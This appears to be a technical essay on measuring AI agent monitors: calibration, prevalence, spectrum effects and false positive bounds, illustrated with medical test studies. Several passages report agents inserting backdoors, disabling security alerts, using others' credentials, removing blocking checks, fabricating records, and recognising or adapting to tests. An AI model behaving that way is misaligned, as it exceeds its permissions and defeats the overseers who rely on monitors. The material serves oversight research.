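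Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher scores contains a smaller share of positives. Each final group's share of positives becomes its probability. A simpler method divides the scores into fixed bins and uses the share of positives in each bin. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, found that binning significantly improved the probabilities from naive Bayes.

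Testers can weight the cases during calibration instead of correcting for prevalence afterwards. King and Zeng weight each case by its class's share of the population divided by that class's share of the sample. The company would give each positive a weight of 0.0002 and each benign trajectory a weight of 1.9998. The fitted probabilities then apply to deployment, so adding the logit shift would correct for prevalence twice. The two methods can give different results with Platt scaling, but they give identical results with isotonic regression. This is because the weights change the share of positives in every group but not the order of those shares. King and Zeng note that weighting is more robust when the curve has the wrong shape, though it uses the data somewhat less efficiently and the usual standard errors are severely biased.

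Isotonic regression can fail badly at the highest scores, which matter most for rare misbehaviour. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring trajectories in the company's test set are all positive. Isotonic regression gives them a probability of 1, and no prevalence correction can lower it. But if 0.1% of benign trajectories in deployment scored that high, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the 500 benign trajectories in the test set did. The company would then get about 40 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day in this range, so the true probability of misbehaviour would be about 4%. Platt scaling avoids a probability of exactly 1, but it does so by extending its curve into a range where the test set has no benign cases.

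Calibration also becomes less reliable when there are few positives. King and Zeng show that logistic regression then underestimates the probability of rare events. In their approximation for a simple model, the intercept is too low by about 1 divided by twice the number of positives, so with five positives the odds come out about 10% too low. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, adds that the problem comes from the small number of rare cases, not their small share of the data. He considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem but 2,000 among 100,000 adequate, though both are 2%.

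### Evidence from medical images

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested recalibration on 30 medical image-classification tasks, with classes less evenly balanced in deployment than in development. The researchers recalibrated each classifier with an affine function, which multiplies the logits by a common factor and adds a constant for each class, and weighted the cases to match the prevalences in deployment. With two classes, this is essentially Platt scaling with case weights.

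A follow-up article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that ignoring a change in prevalence can seriously harm calibration, threshold choice and performance estimates. Its experiments indicate that adjusting a classifier to an estimate of the deployment prevalence could improve decisions and make performance estimates more reliable. The method needs no labelled images from deployment, an advantage that would also help in monitoring. However, the 2023 study tested imbalances only up to 10 to 1. Moving from a balanced set to that ratio shifts the logits by 2.3, compared with 9.2 for the company, so the study provides little evidence about the extreme scores on which rare-event monitoring depends.

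### Monitors that answer in round numbers

A prompted language model usually writes its score as a number in its answer, and these scores take far fewer values than the scale allows. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions from three datasets and give their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

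Dai and Wang studied models' confidence in their own answers rather than their suspicion of an agent, but monitors probably also tend to give round scores. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful plans, prompts its monitor to give precise scores and not only multiples of 5 or 10.

When a monitor scores in round numbers, many trajectories can get the same score, and a threshold can't separate them. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 95 to 60% of positives and 2% of benign trajectories, and a higher score to 10% of positives and 0.05% of benign ones. If the company flags only scores above 95, it gets 500 false alarms a day and catches 10% of positives. If it also flags scores of 95, it gets 20,500 false alarms a day and catches 70% of positives. No threshold gives a result in between. Calibration can't break the ties either. A score of 95 has a likelihood ratio of 30 here,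 so every trajectory with that score has the same 0.3% probability of being positive.

Averaging several answers, as Pramod and colleagues do, produces more distinct scores. Changing the scale may also help, since Dai and Wang found that confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Another option is to ask the model whether a trajectory is suspicious and use the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes". This score is nearly continuous but still needs calibrating. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

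### When a ranking is enough

The prevalence correction adds the same constant to every logit, so it changes every score but not their order. The ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. If reviewers can read 50 trajectories a week, as at Anthropic, the correction doesn't change which 50 have the highest scores. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same probability, so operators should keep the raw scores to order tied cases.

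Developers can get a useful ranking with very few positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, FAR.AI, 2026) compared probes for spam and dishonest answers trained on balanced sets with probes trained on the same positives plus a larger set of negatives, 1,750 for spam or 340 for dishonesty. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by about 0.05 on both tasks. Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC hardly changed. The gains did not clearly carry over when the spam probes, trained on emails, classified text messages, where sensitivity fell by 3 percentage points.

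Tyagi and Heimersheim evaluated ranking on balanced test sets, so their results don't show whether the probes' scores are calibrated. Correcting those scores also requires knowing how the probes were trained. The linear probes were trained with weights that gave both classes equal influence, so a probe trained on 5 positives and 1,750 negatives behaves as if half its training examples had been positive. Using the actual share of positives, 0.3%, in the correction would make the corrected odds 350 times too high.

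Reviewers need probabilities when they combine alerts from different monitors. Suppose one monitor detects sabotage, which has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, and another detects cheating, which has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and both are calibrated on balanced test sets. A sabotage score of 0.999 then corresponds to a probability of 1% and a cheating score of 0.99 to 9%, so sorting by raw score would put the less likely case first.

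Decisions that depend on how harmful each mistake would be also require probabilities. Elkan notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, because the possible loss is so large. Similarly, a 1% chance of sabotage may justify a review when a 9% chance of cheating does not. Calibrated probabilities also help with planning, because their sum is the expected number of positives. If 1,000 trajectories await review and their average probability is 1%, reviewers should expect to find about ten real cases.

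## When do sensitivity and specificity fail to carry over from the test set?

The prevalence correction assumes that positive and benign trajectories each score in deployment as they do in the test set. If the positives added to the test set are unlike real ones, Bayes' rule can give the wrong precision even with the right prevalence.

Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of positive in a test set, weighted by how common each kind is. With two kinds, A and B:

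sensitivity = share of A × detection rate for A + share of B × detection rate for B

The false positive rate is likewise an average over kinds of benign trajectory. Both rates can therefore differ between test and deployment, even with the same monitor, because the mix of cases differs. This is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that clinical studies can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

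### Positives that are too obvious

Suppose all the positives in the company's test set are fairly obvious, and the monitor catches 90% of them. In deployment, 40% of positives are subtle, and the monitor catches those only half as often, or 45% of the time. Its overall sensitivity is then:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 45% = 54% + 18% = 72%

The monitor would miss 28 positives a day instead of 10, and its precision would fall from 0.89% to 0.71%. The company would not notice this from the number of flags, which would drop only from 10,089 to 10,071 a day.

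Test positives tend to be obvious because testers want to be sure of their labels. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its operators did not intend. The researchers secretly gave agents "clearly egregious" side tasks, such as adding a backdoor with administrator rights to a cloud system. Real misbehaviour can look quite different. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. A monitor that looks for signs of a hidden plan could easily miss this.

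Quality checks on synthetic data can also remove the subtle cases. If a language model discards every positive it doesn't recognise as misbehaviour, and a similar model serves as the monitor, the discarded cases will often be ones the monitor would have missed. In the example above, discarding all the subtle positives would raise measured sensitivity from 72% to 90%. Storf and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the filtering model which harmful strategy the agent was supposed to follow. The filter then only has to confirm that the agent followed it, which is easier than finding the misbehaviour unaided.

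Recorded incidents can also leave out subtle cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this result is not very informative if employees only catch obvious misbehaviour.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the spectrum effect using diseases that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose for diabetes. Measurement errors mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off, so a test looks better when few people are near it. They simulated two populations with the same prevalence, 20%. In the one with many people near the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, where the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was 17 in the first population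 and 98 in the second.

Misbehaviour is also often a matter of degree. An agent might open one file it did not need or copy a whole customer database. A test set containing only database thefts and flawless sessions has no cases near the boundary.

### How much separate sampling inflates accuracy

Most enriched test sets for monitors are built like case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with a disease separately from people without it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, warns that recruiting this way often selects people whose true disease status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice.

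Medical researchers have measured the effect by comparing studies of the same test. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result for someone with the disease divided by the odds for someone without it. For the company's monitor, this ratio is (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 891. In an analysis of 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, the ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in evaluations that compared ill people with a separate control group as in those that tested a clinical population.

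A later analysis of 487 studies found a ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. However, only five studies had this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so the result is compatible with no inflation. The effect also varied by test, and was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

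These results show that separate sampling can inflate accuracy considerably, but they don't provide a correction factor for agent monitors. Even if we knew the factor, we wouldn't know which of the two rates was wrong. Suppose the company's true diagnostic odds ratio were 297, a third of the measured value. If the whole error were in sensitivity, the true sensitivity would be 75% and precision in deployment would be 0.74%. If it were all in the false positive rate, that rate would be 2.9% and precision would be 0.31%. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, which covers research on many flaws in diagnostic studies, found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect results. Across all the flaws with consistent evidence, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

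### Benign cases that are too easy

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in patients with a cough or sore throat. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the first study's figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct, but the second study's imply only 50%. Orthopaedic patients are poor controls because most of them don't have a cough or sore throat, and the doctor needs to distinguish bacterial infections from other illnesses with those symptoms.

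The equivalent mistake for a monitor is to take benign cases from tasks that rarely look suspicious. Suppose the company's 500 benign trajectories all come from ordinary programming, and the monitor flags 1% of them. In deployment, 5% of benign trajectories involve system administration, where agents have good reasons to delete files and change permissions, and the monitor flags 20% of those. The overall false positive rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, nearly double the rate on the test set.

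The table compares this change with that caused by subtle positives.

| Difference from the test set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Missed positives a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| 40% of positives are subtle | 72% | 1% | 28 | 9,999 | 0.71% |
| 5% of benign cases are system administration | 90% | 1.95% | 10 | 19,498 | 0.46% |
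| Both | 72% | 1.95% | 28 | 19,498 | 0.37% |

The system administration tasks reduce precision more, but reviewers would quickly notice the extra false alarms once they started reading flagged trajectories. The 18 extra missed positives are much harder to discover, because nobody reads unflagged trajectories unless the company arranges it.

The benign cases left after an earlier filter are also harder, because the filter has removed the easy ones. A monitor that reads only another monitor's flags therefore needs a separate false positive rate, measured on those flagged cases.

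### Why accuracy varies with prevalence

In medical practice, sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence, although in principle they do not depend on it. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed that sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose.

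*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis on 6,909 studies, comparing studies of the same test divided into quarters by prevalence. In the highest-prevalence quarter, the odds of correctly identifying an ill person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, while the odds of correctly identifying a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity at high prevalence, doubling its false positive rate from 5% to about 10%.

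These changes probably come from differences between patients rather than from prevalence itself. Specialist clinics see more patients with the disease, and those cases tend to be more severe and so easier to detect. The clinics' other patients often have similar illnesses, which makes the disease harder to rule out. Murad and colleagues therefore suggest that prevalence may be a surrogate for disease severity.

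An operator could see the same pattern when moving a monitor between workplaces. If agents in one research group often try to get around restrictions, they may do so more blatantly than agents elsewhere, and their harmless work may also look more suspicious. The monitor could have both a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in this group than in customer support. However, we can't use the medical results to adjust rates from an enriched test set. Murad and colleagues excluded case-control studies because researchers set the share of ill people in them, so that share isn't a reliable guide to prevalence or severity. For the same reason, we can't infer how severe the positives in a test set are from the fact that they make up 50% of it.

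### Labels that follow a different definition

A monitor's measured sensitivity applies to whatever the testers counted as positive. Storf and colleagues counted a trajectory as positive only if an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed its harmful side task. They excluded trajectories in which the agent received a side task but did not complete it, which were about 49% of those with a side task. This gives reliable labels, but an operator would probably also want to know about agents that attempted sabotage and failed.

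Sensitivity could rise or fall. A failed attempt may be easy to notice because the agent tries one command after another, or hard because the agent gives up early. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of completed attempts, and 49% of all attempts fail. Its sensitivity to all attempts would be 0.51 × 90% = 46% if it caught none of the failed ones, and 46% + 49% = 95% if it caught all of them.

The prevalence used in Bayes' rule has to follow the same definition of misbehaviour as the sensitivity. If a company measured sensitivity on deliberate sabotage but used the 0.2% prevalence that Anthropic detected for a broader category of misbehaviour, it would overestimate how many of its flags are sabotage. It should either use the prevalence of sabotage or measure sensitivity on the broader category.

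Labels can also depend on the monitor's result. In the analysis of 218 evaluations of medical tests, some studies confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Their diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high as those of studies that used one method for everyone. Something similar happens if a company's reviewers read flagged trajectories in full but only skim the others. Misbehaviour they miss in unflagged trajectories counts as benign, which makes the monitor look more sensitive than it is. Testers can avoid this by having reviewers label every trajectory the same way, without seeing the monitor's score.

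### Monitors that learn the features of the test

Synthetic positives may share features unrelated to misbehaviour, such as tool output that looks too tidy. A monitor trained or chosen using such data can end up detecting these features, and its performance will drop when they are absent.

Storf and colleagues studied this by selecting monitors on synthetic trajectories and testing them on more realistic ones. They started from a "constitution", a written description of scheming, and used two methods to turn it into examples. In STRIDE, one model wrote the whole transcript, including the tools' output, and revised it after another model judged its realism. In Gloom, one model played an agent with a harmful goal and another simulated the tools. Each method produced 1,000 trajectories, half of them with scheming.

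The researchers tried 15 prompts on three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, to find the best monitor for each synthetic dataset. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 trajectories from ControlArena, in which agents run real code in isolated environments. Half of the agents had received a harmful side task, but the researchers removed that instruction and the agents' reasoning from the trajectories before giving them to the monitors.

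The performance measure was partial AUROC, the average sensitivity over false positive rates from 0% to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random scoring gives 0.1. The monitors chosen on Gloom and STRIDE scored 0.853 and 0.866 on ControlArena. Prompts that did better on synthetic data also tended to do better on ControlArena, although the best prompt on Gloom scored slightly lower on ControlArena than the median prompt.

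Further optimisation rarely helped. The researchers revised the prompts by hand after analysing errors, and also used programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Only manual revision on STRIDE significantly improved the monitor on ControlArena, while other attempts had no clear effect or made it worse. From reading the results, the researchers concluded that optimisation was increasingly fitting the prompts to quirks of the synthetic data.

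But differences between the datasets do not seem to fully explain the limit on performance. Storf and colleagues also optimised a monitor on 1,000 separate ControlArena trajectories, and it reached 0.81, no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data. They caution that this was a limited attempt. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the synthetic data also did not work significantly better than choosing a good prompt for it.

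The study is good evidence that synthetic positives can help developers choose between monitors. It doesn't show that a threshold set on synthetic data would have the same sensitivity and false positive rate elsewhere, since the ranking of monitors can stay the same even when both rates change. The range of false positive rates is also far too wide for the company, which would get almost 200,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 20%.

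The ControlArena positives may have their own artefacts because the agents were following instructions to misbehave. Some agents left comments about making their behaviour "subtle", which the monitors used as evidence. An agent that developed a harmful goal without instructions might not leave such comments. Other cues, such as needlessly complicated code or a mismatch between what the agent tells the user and what it does, seem more likely to appear in real cases.

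Testers can look for artefacts by running the monitor on benign trajectories from the same synthetic pipeline as the positives. If the monitor flags 10% of synthetic benign trajectories but 1% of real ones from similar tasks, it is probably responding partly to signs that the data is synthetic. Testers can also edit a suspicious feature out of the positives and measure how far sensitivity falls.

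### Agents that recognise a test

Agents can also behave differently because they realise they are being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how a task is graded. It found that such reasoning increased during parts of the training of o3 and newer models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

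In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models that often engage in metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle and try to get past it. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates did not match those in production.

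If an agent misbehaves twice as often in tests than in deployment but in the same way, the monitor's sensitivity carries over, and only an estimate of prevalence from those tests would be wrong. Sensitivity changes if the agent misbehaves more openly in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake, or more carefully because it expects an inspection. An agent may also write in its reasoning that the task looks like a test. If this happens more often in staged positives than in benign traffic, a monitor that reads the reasoning can rely on these remarks instead of signs of misbehaviour. Agents that deliberately adapt to a monitor pose a harder problem, because their behaviour depends on what the monitor can detect.

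OpenAI says models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. A test set that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next, so staged positives need replacing as agents improve, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Making the test set more like deployment

The most reliable source of benign cases is a random sample of the traffic the monitor will read. The sample contains system administration and every other common task in the right proportions, so estimating the false positive rate requires no assumptions about which tasks look suspicious. The estimate applies only to the time and place of the sample, so the company should repeat the measurement when it adds users, tools or a new agent. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because real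 user conversations are private.

Real traffic can also make staged tests more convincing. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations and has a new model continue them. OpenAI used it on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations to track 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models labelled these simulations as tests about as rarely as they labelled real conversations as tests. For 13 kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by more than half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

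This study tested forecasts of the models' behaviour, not a monitor's sensitivity. Rare misbehaviour also remains rare in replayed traffic. The simulations are less realistic for agents than for chat. When an agent makes a tool call that is not in the original record, another language model has to generate the response, and inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is artificial.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to find rarer misbehaviour by repeatedly changing a task and observing how the model responds. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such cases can broaden the range of positives in a test set. But the auditors search for conditions that produce misbehaviour, so the mix of cases they find will differ from the mix in deployment.

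Testers can also add matched negatives, which resemble the positives but contain no misbehaviour. For example, they could pair an agent that deletes logs to hide a mistake with one that deletes logs because the user asked it to. Testers should report the false positive rate on matched negatives separately, because mixing 250 of them with 250 ordinary benign trajectories would give a rate that applies to neither group.

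### Separate rates and bounds

Testers can make their results easier to transfer by reporting them separately for each stratum, or group of similar cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend publishing enough detail for readers to assess a possible spectrum effect, and Murad and colleagues advise analysing results separately by severity when severity varies widely. For a monitor, testers could define strata by the type of task, the type of misbehaviour and how well the agent hid it.

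The monitor failures in the study by Storf and colleagues suggest some useful strata. Some agents openly disclosed a suspicious action but made it sound harmless. Others gave a plausible technical reason for it or presented it as extra help for the user. A test set with enough examples of each would show whether sensitivity is low for one of them even when it is high overall.

With rates for each stratum, an operator can recalculate the average for its own mix of cases. The operator rarely knows how many real positives are subtle, so it makes more sense to calculate a range. Suppose the company believes that 20% to 70% of real positives are subtle. The monitor detects 90% of obvious positives and 45% of subtle ones, so its sensitivity is between 58.5% and 81%, and it misses between 19 and about 42 positives a day. If system administration makes up 2% to 10% of benign traffic, the false positive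 rate is between 1.38% and 2.9%. Precision is then 0.20% with the worst values of both rates and 0.58% with the best. The original test's single estimate of 0.89% is above this range.

Dividing cases into strata leaves fewer cases for estimating each rate. If the company splits its 500 positives evenly into ten strata, each rate comes from only 50 trajectories and is much less certain. The range above does not include this uncertainty, so a full calculation would give a wider range.

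Deployment may also contain kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the test set. Suppose the company allows for up to 10% of positives to be of these unknown kinds. The monitor might catch none or all of them, so the lower bound on sensitivity becomes 0.9 × 58.5% = 53%, and the upper bound becomes 0.9 × 81% + 10% = 83%. Testing more examples of the known kinds would not reduce this added uncertainty.

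## How much test data does a very low false positive rate require?

The company's estimate of a 1% false positive rate comes from five alarms on 500 benign trajectories. Another 500 trajectories from the same source could easily have produced three alarms or eight. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 2.3%. If the true rate were 0.33%, there would be a 2.5% chance of five or more alarms, and if it were 2.3%, there would be the same chance of five or fewer. In deployment, these two rates would produce about 3,000 and 23,000 false alarms a day.

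The same test measures sensitivity much more precisely. The monitor caught 450 of 500 positives, which gives an interval from 87.0% to 92.5%. With 5,000 positives and the same detection rate, the interval would shrink to 89.1% to 90.8%. But adding positives doesn't make the false positive rate estimate more precise, because only benign trajectories can cause false alarms.

### The rule of three

A monitor that raises no alarms on n benign trajectories may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trajectories are independent, the chance of no alarms is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the rate:

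p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that if an event did not occur in n patients, it could quite possibly occur three times in another n patients.

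*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a test of this kind for a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe raised none on 75 benign cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 4% on the false positive rate, and Gao's two-sided interval extends to 4.8%. The probe also caught only 2 of 38 positives, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that it is useful.

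Suppose the company wants half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and expects to keep a sensitivity of 90% at a stricter threshold. By Bayes' rule, the false positive rate can be at most 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the company needs about 33,300 benign trajectories with no alarms. It would need about 3,700 if it wanted 10% of its flags to be correct, and about 300,000 if it wanted 90%.

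Even a good monitor will often fail a test that allows no alarms. A monitor with an actual false positive rate of 0.003%, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of raising no alarms on 33,300 trajectories. A larger test can allow a few alarms and still support the same conclusion.

| False alarms allowed | Benign trajectories needed to show a rate below 0.009% | Chance that a monitor with a true rate of 0.003% passes |
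|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 37% |
| 1 | 52,700 | 53% |
| 2 | 70,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 117,000 | 86% |
| 10 | 188,000 | 97% |

Before testing, the company should choose the size of the test and the number of alarms allowed. If it keeps adding trajectories until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Carrying the uncertainty through to precision

The company can combine the uncertainties in sensitivity, the false positive rate and prevalence by simulation. It draws a value for each quantity from a distribution that describes what it knows, calculates precision, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% interval for precision.

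A beta distribution is a natural choice for the two rates. Its parameters are the two counts from the test plus one each, so the company draws sensitivity from Beta(451, 51) and the false positive rate from Beta(6, 496). Suppose the company is also 95% sure that prevalence is within a factor of three of 1 in 10,000, and draws it from a log-normal distribution with that 95% range.

| Quantities that vary | Middle 95% of precision |
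|---|---|
| Sensitivity only | 0.86%–0.91% |
| False positive rate only | 0.39%–2.0% |
| Prevalence only | 0.30%–2.6% |
| All three | 0.21%–3.2% |
| All three, after 500 alarms on 50,000 benign trajectories | 0.30%–2.6% |

Prevalence contributes most to the uncertainty, closely followed by the false positive rate. With 50,000 benign trajectories, almost all of the uncertainty comes from prevalence, so testing the monitor further would hardly narrow the interval. Sensitivity contributes little, but the simulation includes only its sampling error and not a possible spectrum effect.

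A formula for the standard error explains the difference between the two rates. van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*, give a version for studies that sample people with and without a disease separately. For a known prevalence, the squared standard error of the logit of precision is:

(1 − sensitivity) / (sensitivity × number of positives) + (1 − false positive rate) / (false positive rate × number of benign cases)

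For the company, the first term is 0.0002 and the second is 0.198, almost 900 times as large. When false alarms are rare, the second term is roughly 1 divided by the number of false alarms in the test. Five false alarms therefore give a standard error of about 45% of the estimated odds, and 100 would give about 10%.

van Zaane and colleagues warn that counting reweighted cases as real observations makes the interval too narrow. With the company's 49,995 weighted false alarms, the usual formula for a proportion would give a precision of 0.89% plus or minus only 0.08 percentage points. In their simulations, the best intervals came from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the original cases with replacement. However, their tests flagged over a third of patients. A bootstrap is useless if the monitor raised no false alarms, because none of the new test sets will contain any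 either.

In 2020, a similar mistake affected a widely reported study of coronavirus antibodies. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, found antibodies in 50 (1.5%), and estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. But the test had given false positives for 2 of 401 people known to be uninfected, and the exact interval for that error rate extends to about 1.8%, so all 50 positive results could have been false. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) allowed for the uncertainty in both error rates and estimated that 0% to 1.8% of the county had been infected. They found that most of the uncertainty came from specificity.

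When there are no false alarms, the choice of prior matters more. After 33,300 trajectories without an alarm, a uniform prior gives an average false positive rate of 0.003%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.0015%. With 90% sensitivity, these rates give precisions of 75% and 86%, compared with 50% at the rule-of-three bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting recommendations and that conservative upper bounds can be counterproductive in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. A company that uses the worst value for each of three quantities will get a precision well below the lower end of a 95% interval.

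### Repeated tasks and users

All of these calculations assume independent trajectories. If the company runs 333 tasks 100 times each, it has 33,300 trajectories but only 333 different tasks, and a monitor that misreads one run of a task will probably misread others. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trajectories per task and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two runs of the same task. With a correlation of 0.1, the 33,300 trajectories are worth about 3,060 independent ones, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.009% to about 0.1%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 333 and the bound is 0.9%. The company can't estimate the correlation from a test that produced no alarms, so counting tasks rather than trajectories is the cautious choice.

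Gao uses this cautious approach. In an experiment with an agent that operates a web-based customer database, the test runs alone produced 2,237 scored steps, but the benign data reserved for choosing a threshold came from only 23 task templates. Certifying a false positive rate of 10% requires at least 29 independent benign cases, and certifying 5% requires at least 59, so Gao did not set a threshold.

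Repeated users cause the same problem. If all five of the company's false alarms came from one engineer with an unusual workflow, they have a single source, and the next 500 trajectories might include no such engineers or several. A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole users or tasks instead of single trajectories.

The interval also has to allow for error rates that differ between settings. Gelman and Carpenter note that the 13 studies of the test's specificity that the antibody researchers later collected were not consistent with a constant error rate. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own rate and estimated how much the rates varied. A company whose false positive rate varies between teams or weeks needs benign data from many teams and weeks, since a huge sample from one afternoon would give a much too narrow interval.

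### Positives among the benign cases

The company handles 33,300 trajectories in about 48 minutes, so it could use ordinary traffic, spread over several weeks, as its benign set. The few positives in that traffic hardly affect a false positive rate of 1%, but at 0.009% they would account for half of the alarms. Gelman and Carpenter's formula for the share of positive results also gives the share of supposedly benign traffic that the monitor flags:

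apparent false positive rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × true false positive rate

With a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the first term is 0.009%. A monitor that never raised a false alarm would still appear to have a false positive rate of 0.009%, and its calculated precision would be 50% instead of 100%. It would have only a 5% chance of passing the test with no alarms, because the 33,300 trajectories would include about three positives that it would flag.

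Subtracting the first term would require an accurate value for prevalence, so it is better to have people read the flagged trajectories and remove the real positives. Positives the monitor missed can stay in the set, since three or four among 33,300 barely change the denominator. At a false positive rate of 0.009%, a full day's traffic would produce about 90 true and 90 false alarms. Reading all 180 would take nearly four weeks at Anthropic's pace of 50 a week. The 90 false alarms would give an interval of about 0.007% to 0.011%, assuming the trajectories are independent and the reviewers make no mistakes. If the reviewers failed to recognise 20% of the real positives, they would count 108 false alarms instead of 90.

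### Extrapolating with a model of the ROC curve

Before deployment, a developer may have too few benign trajectories to measure very low false positive rates directly. It can instead fit a curve to the rates it can measure and extrapolate to lower ones. This requires an assumption about the curve's shape where there are no data.

The binormal model assumes that some transformation of the scores gives both positives and benign cases a normal distribution. The ROC curve then becomes a straight line when each rate is converted to a normal quantile, the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) fits such curves to mammography data by drawing a line through the converted rates. The bilogistic model uses logits instead of normal quantiles. Gao cites work from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,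 that describes the ROC curves of monitors as straight lines in logit space.

The choice between the models matters more as the false positive rate falls. The company has measured a sensitivity of 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 95% at 5%. Both models fit these two points exactly but give different predictions elsewhere.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity, binormal | Sensitivity, bilogistic |
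|---|---|---|
| 5% (measured) | 95% | 95% |
| 1% (measured) | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% (extrapolated) | 81% | 76% |
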